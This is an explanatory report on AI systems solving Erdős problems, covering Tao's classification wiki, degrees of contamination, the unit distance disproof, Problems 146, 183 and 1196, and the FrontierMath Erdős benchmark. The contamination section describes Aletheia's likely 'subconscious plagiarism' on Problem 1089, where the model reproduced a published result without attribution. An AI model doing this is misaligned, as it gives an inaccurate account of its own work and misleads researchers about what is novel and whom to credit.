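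Problem 935 concerns the powerful part of a number, which is what remains after removing the primes that divide it only once. Aletheia answered one of the problem's three questions by finding infinitely many n for which n and n + 1 are both entirely powerful and n + 2 is divisible by the square of a large prime. After the paper appeared, Wouter van Doorn, one of the most active contributors to Bloom's site, pointed out that the question was almost identical to part of Problem 367. He had posted the same construction there on 20 November, about two weeks before Aletheia ran.

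The remaining four results are modest. Problem 652 follows immediately from existing results, and Aletheia answered only one part of a larger question for 654 and 1040. The team considered 1051 slightly non-trivial and of mild wider interest, but thought that none of the four would make a research paper by itself. For five of the other nine problems, Aletheia identified a solution already in print. For the last four, including 935, it produced a solution that humans later found elsewhere.

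Problem 397, one of those four, asks whether two products of central binomial coefficients, the numbers C(2m, m), can be equal in only finitely many ways if no m appears twice. Aletheia found an infinite family of equal products, the first of which is 20 × 70 × C(100, 50) = 6 × 924 × C(98, 49). GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle later found the same family. People then discovered that, much as Bloom had guessed for Problem 124, the problem was essentially a question from the 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. A poster on a competition forum had called that question "too easy".

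### How Tao's wiki classifies AI contributions

As these cases accumulated, Tao set up a public wiki to record what AI had contributed to each problem. It separates work in which human involvement was "non-significant" from human–AI collaboration, and divides the first group by what people knew about related literature. *From Solvers to Research* counted the entries on 4 September 2026. By then updates to the wiki had stopped, and its data ran to 30 June.

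| Category | Problems | Meaning |
|---|---:|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | Little human involvement; no comparable literature known |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | Little human involvement; comparable literature found afterwards |
| AI building on literature | 37 | Little human involvement; comparable literature known beforehand |
| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | Significant human involvement |
| Literature search | 77 | AI search for earlier or related work |
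| Formalization | 184 | A proof or result put into a proof-checking language |
| Rewriting | 9 | Help with exposition |
| Computation | 3 | Help with calculations |

One problem can appear in several categories, and the entries include partial, incorrect and unverified results, so these figures are not a count of solved problems. The wiki also doesn't record how many problems people tried without success.

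The first two rows cover at most 81 problems for which people initially knew of no comparable literature. People later found such literature for 24 of them, roughly three in ten, and further discoveries could raise that share. The AI proof of Problem 281, for example, moved from the first category to the second when the earlier solution was found.

### Degrees of contamination

Contamination is the degree to which an AI solution already existed in the literature, and so perhaps in the model's training data. Tao treats it as a spectrum that runs from reproducing a solution to recombining known methods. The solutions to Problems 397 and 728 both relied on familiar mathematics, which a yes-or-no answer would obscure. Problem 397 is near the reproduction end because an essentially identical solution existed, and Problem 728 is nearer the recombination end. Others fall in between, such as Problem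 205, where GPT-5.2 Pro's proof resembles a heuristic argument that van Doorn had posted on the site.

Where a solution falls on this spectrum doesn't show how the model arrived at it. For Problem 935, Feng and colleagues checked Aletheia's logs and found that it had not opened the page with van Doorn's comment giving the construction. The comment was also too recent to have been in the base model's training data. Both findings are good evidence that Aletheia did not copy from him, though the construction uses standard ideas that it could have learned elsewhere.

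By contrast, the researchers consider Aletheia's solution to Problem 1089 a very likely case of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training without attribution. A log of what the agent read can't rule this out. Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper that contains the answer, but it repeatedly mentioned that paper's sequel.

They also ask why AI solutions to Erdős problems turn out to be redundant so much more often than human research does. They answer that many of these solutions are so simple that nobody would have paid attention to them if a human had found them. They think it plausible that people had already found even the solutions with no known precedent, but had not considered them worth publishing.

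In the thread on Problem 124, TongKe Xue asked whether anyone could measure how close Aristotle's proof was to the nearest proof in its training data. Xue noted that this would be difficult because AI labs keep their training data private.

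## AI results that Bloom regards as significant research

Specialists had spent years on Problem 1196, so they could say fairly precisely how an AI proof differed from earlier work. Bloom was much warmer about this proof than he had been about Problem 124.

### Problem 1196 and "the first Book Proof"

Problem 1196 concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Each member a has the weight 1/(a log a), and a set's total is the sum of its members' weights. Jared Duker Lichtman, now at Stanford University, proved in his doctoral thesis that the primes have the largest total of any primitive set, about 1.64. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member is at least x, the upper limit on the total falls to 1 as x grows. Lichtman had proved that it falls to at most about 1.399.

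On 13 April 2026, Liam Price gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Price was 23, had no advanced training in mathematics and didn't know the problem's history. He told the model not to search the internet and warned that the proof might need "non-trivial, creative and novel elements", according to a copy of his prompt that a reader posted in pr337h4m's thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. Six months earlier, Sawhney and Sellke had given GPT-5 nearly the opposite instruction. The model worked on Price's prompt for 80 minutes and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, took another 30 to write up the result as a paper.

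Earlier attempts had all begun with much the same moves. The AI proof instead uses the von Mangoldt function Λ, a standard tool in other parts of number theory. Λ(q) is log p if q is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. Its values at the divisors of n add up to log n, so dividing them by log n turns them into probabilities. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Define a random walk that moves from n down to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n. From 12, for example, it goes to 4 with probability 44%, and to 6 or 3 with probability 28% each.
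2. Each number on a walk divides the one before it, so no walk can meet a primitive set twice.
3. Start walks far out among the large numbers, in such proportions that the traffic through each n is about 1/(n log n). The rule in step 1 almost preserves this pattern on the way down.
4. The total traffic that drops below x is then about 1. The traffic through the primitive set can't exceed it, and that traffic is roughly the sum of the weights.

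In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), Alexeev, Barreto and six colleagues, including Price, Lichtman and Tao, tidied this into a proof that the total exceeds 1 by at most a constant divided by log x. With varying amounts of AI help, they also used the method to prove a second 1966 conjecture, Problem 1217, and to give a shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem about the primes. These further results are the best evidence that the idea has value beyond one problem.

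Tao told Scientific American that the people who had looked at the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one", and that the method's long-term significance was still undecided. Lichtman said the raw output was "quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. It is unclear how the model arrived at the idea. In the discussion beneath Bloom's entry, *Erdős Problem #1196*, one commenter read the published summary of the model's reasoning and found many dead ends but no mention of the von Mangoldt function.

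Lichtman wrote on X that he had mentioned the proof of Erdős problem 1196 to Bloom, who replied, "perhaps the first Book Proof from AI?" Erdős liked to talk about The Book, in which God writes down the most elegant proofs. Lichtman had already called this a Book proof in a post quoted by Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). Bloom's remark is second-hand and tentative, and it concerns the proof's elegance rather than the problem's importance. When Bloom later named the AI solutions he considered a watershed, he did not include 1196.

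### The disproof of the unit distance conjecture

Three days after Price's prompt, Bloom published a blog post with the "somewhat tongue in cheek" title "Top 10 Erdős Problems". He wanted to correct some people who had concluded from AI's success with easy problems that all of Erdős's problems were trivial. The list included Problem 90, the unit distance problem. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved it.

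The unit distance problem is to place n points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős showed that a suitably scaled square grid gives n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, for some constant c > 0, which is only a little more than n. He conjectured that the best possible exponent tends to 1 as n grows. The best upper bound, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3). OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof in which ε is only about 6 × 10^(−38), but any positive constant is enough to refute the conjecture.

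The construction generalises Erdős's grid, whose points one can treat as the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi with a and b whole. A distance occurs often in the grid if its square is a sum of two squares in many ways, and rescaling the grid makes that distance 1. The AI replaced the Gaussian integers with numbers from much larger systems, called number fields, and allowed fractions with a fixed denominator. These numbers form a lattice in a space of many dimensions, where each coordinate is a complex number and therefore a point in the plane. If a lattice element has absolute value 1 in every coordinate, adding it to a lattice point moves each coordinate a distance of exactly 1. If there are many such elements, taking a bounded piece of the lattice and keeping a single coordinate of each point gives a set of points in the plane with many unit distances. The number of points grows exponentially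 with the dimension, so the number of these elements must grow exponentially too, and fast enough. Class field theory, including a theorem of Golod and Shafarevich, provides an infinite sequence of number fields in which it does.

### Bloom's assessment of the disproof

In one of the nine individual commentaries in Alon and colleagues' paper, Bloom calls it "both surprising and impressive" that an AI solved a problem of this calibre. Erdős had offered $500 for a proof or a disproof, so Bloom says one can "unambiguously" credit the AI with solving a $500 problem. He had expected AI to make progress eventually on at least a couple of his top ten problems, but not a month after he posted the list.

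Bloom's surprise faded somewhat as he learned the details. He writes that a proof of the conjecture would have been "truly incredible", but this was a counterexample, which in hindsight looked like a natural, though "highly non-trivial", generalisation of what Erdős had done. Gowers had a similar experience. He misheard the news on a video call, thought the model had proved the conjecture, and spent an evening adjusting his view of the world. He found it "a big relief" to learn the next morning that the model had disproved it.

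Bloom suggests that people had missed the construction because finding it required a good mathematician who would do four unlikely things:

1. spend significant time on the conjecture at all;
2. seriously try to disprove it, although Erdős kept saying that it was true;
3. believe that other number fields were worth the effort;
4. know enough class field theory to see that existing theorems could finish the job.

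The other commentaries give this some support. Alon thinks every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, so the first condition was probably the easiest to meet. Gowers writes that it never occurred to him to look for a disproof. The third condition is harder to assess. According to the paper's introduction, using number fields to look for counterexamples was "not altogether new", and Bloom refers readers to his co-authors Will Sawin and Jacob Tsimerman for how someone might have started on this approach and given up.

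The AI met all four conditions. Bloom attributes its success to "superhuman levels of patience" combined with familiarity with a vast range of technical machinery. He also gives existing mathematics much of the credit, and the paper's abstract attributes crucial ideas to three earlier groups of mathematicians. One new idea was to let the size of the number fields grow without limit. Gowers tried to judge the proof's difficulty by asking how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. He guessed fairly few, and fewer than for Guth and Katz's celebrated near-solution of Erdős's distinct distances problem. He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation".

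Bloom also asks whether the proof has taught anyone something new about discrete geometry, and answers "a moderated yes". Number theory is evidently more relevant to such questions than people suspected, but the disproof lacks the new geometric tools he would have expected from a proof of the conjecture.

Bloom predicted that number theorists would soon look closely at other problems in the field, and he was one of those who did. Quanta Magazine reports that he and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The conjecture is, roughly, that a finite set of numbers must produce many different sums or many different products. The version for whole numbers was still open in August 2026.

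Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Physics World quoted Bloom as saying that AI did much better at some types of mathematics than others. He said that, to the best of his knowledge, it "hasn't done anything interesting in category theory", a particularly abstract field.

### Problems 146 and 183

By September 2026 Bloom ranked two more solutions alongside the disproof. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. They make an exception for Problems 90, 146 and 183, all famous in their fields and the subject of numerous papers. They call AI's solutions to these problems "a watershed moment in the ability of AI to conduct meaningful mathematical research". An internal version of OpenAI's Astra model solved 146 and 183, and the company published the results on 1 August in *Ten advances in mathematics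 and theoretical computer science*.

In Problem 183, every pair of points in a set is joined by an edge, and each edge is given one of k colours. With enough points, some triangle must have all three sides the same colour. The smallest number of points that guarantees this is 6 for two colours and 17 for three. Erdős wanted to know how fast this number grows with k, and in particular whether its k-th root approaches a finite limit, which would mean that the number grows roughly like C^k for some constant C. The catalogue entry *Multi-color Ramsey number for triangles* lists a $100 prize for settling this and gives a lower bound that grows like 3.17^k. OpenAI's model proved a lower bound that outgrows C^k for every constant C, so the limit is infinite.

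Problem 146 concerns the Turán number of a graph H, the largest number of edges that a graph on n vertices can have without containing a copy of H. Mathematicians understand these numbers poorly when H is bipartite. A graph is r-degenerate if every piece of it has a vertex with at most r neighbours within that piece. The conjecture is that the Turán number of an r-degenerate bipartite graph is at most a constant times n^(2 − 1/r). For trees, r is 1 and the bound is proportional to n. A cycle of four vertices has r = 2, and its Turán number grows like n^(3/2), which matches the bound. The conjecture would therefore bound a quantity that is hard to compute using one that is easy to find from H. OpenAI lists the problem as resolved but doesn't state in its summary whether the conjecture is true.

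The company adds that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at its public rates. It gives no figure for the problems its model tried and failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom, following Tao, object to this kind of evidence because it is "a numerator without a denominator".

### FrontierMath Erdős

The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark provides a set of problems against which to count AI's significant results. Bloom had previously criticised the use of his site as a measure of AI progress, partly because its problems are so uneven. For the benchmark, he went through the 652 problems then listed as open and chose those that seemed most interesting and difficult. Each had to be hard and important enough that a human's solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He calls the choice "very personal and subjective", and seven of the problems are about Sidon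 sets, one of his favourite topics. The benchmark contains 68 conjectures from 65 problems. One problem, which asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always differ, appears three times, once for each possible answer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports Bloom's rough estimate that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before then.

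A model receives each conjecture in Lean and must prove it or its negation. It has one attempt, $300 and 72 hours. It can't use the internet, but it has an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. In the first results, published on 1 September 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none.

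A model can find a correct argument and still score zero, because it also has to write the argument in Lean, which can be a huge job. The AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but Epoch AI reports that the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to build up a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

Further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets, brought its total to five. They don't count towards the score.

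| Problem | Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If n whole numbers up to N have subsets with all different sums, N is at least a constant times 2^n | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | A graph can need infinitely many colours even if deleting very few edges makes any finite piece bipartite | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | The number of primes dividing the pairwise sums of n numbers must grow faster than log n | Proved | 4 of 4 |
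| 548 | A graph on n vertices with more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree on k vertices | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Every fraction from 1 up to, but not including, 2 is the growth exponent of some bipartite graph's Turán number | Proved | 1 of 3 |

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Erdős called Problem 1, which dates from 1931, "perhaps my first serious problem". Problem 74 comes from the 1982 paper that GPT-5 found for Problem 750. Less than a year after that search, another OpenAI model disproved one of the paper's conjectures.

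The scores soon stopped reflecting what AI could do. The benchmark page for Adamczewski and Bloom's problems listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The 17 include solutions from any source, so they are not any one model's score. Bloom made his "watershed" remark before the October release.

### Open problems and new ideas

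Researchers test models on open problems mainly because there is no complete solution to copy. This works only if the problems really are open, and Bloom's "open" label has been wrong before. The label is more reliable for these problems than for his site as a whole, because specialists have worked on most of them for decades and would probably know of a solution.

A solution to an open problem need not contain a significant new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom write that such solutions often combine existing techniques, and that a famously difficult problem "may fall to a small tweak" that everyone had missed. These solutions fall in the middle of Tao's contamination spectrum, and it can take experts a long time to decide how new an argument is. For example, Bloom saw the unit distance disproof as an extension of Erdős's construction using existing theory, but he still counted it among the watershed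 results because the problem was important and so many people had failed to solve it.

Bloom calls the AI proof of Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, "surprisingly short and elegant". In a graph with n vertices and m edges, there are exactly 2m(n − 1)! ways to list all the vertices in order and then pick a later vertex that is joined to the first. According to Bloom's summary, an inductive argument shows that this count is at most (k − 2)n! if the graph is missing some tree on k vertices. Comparing the two gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, which is the conjecture. Bloom considers the proof of 571 the hardest of the five and says it will take time to understand how it relates to earlier work.

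### Papers that no human has read

Bloom was surprised that most of the new results before May 2026 came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models. He told Quanta Magazine that the same openness had created "a huge challenge", because people without much mathematical background were posting papers of 100 to 200 pages in which AI had produced the proof, checked it and written it up. He said that no human had read these papers and that none would.

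Bloom's complaint is about checking, and an amateur can get a proof checked properly. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify what the models give him, but he and Barreto found people who did, and for Problem 1196 this led to the paper with Tao and Lichtman. OpenAI asked specialists to check its disproof of the unit distance conjecture before announcing it. They found the argument correct and then improved it. The AI had used many primes to build its special elements, and Sawin saw after reading the proof that one was enough. Bloom wrote that humans still have a "vital role" in digesting and improving such proofs.

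Bloom is confident that the five benchmark proofs are right because Lean accepted them, but he says nobody has properly "digested" them. Lean could check a 200-page argument without anyone reading it, but that wouldn't help anyone understand it. He has posted informal explanations on his site as placeholders until experts write full papers. The AI wrote its disproof of Problem 1 in terms of matrices, and while working through it Bloom recast it in terms of lattices, which he found more natural.
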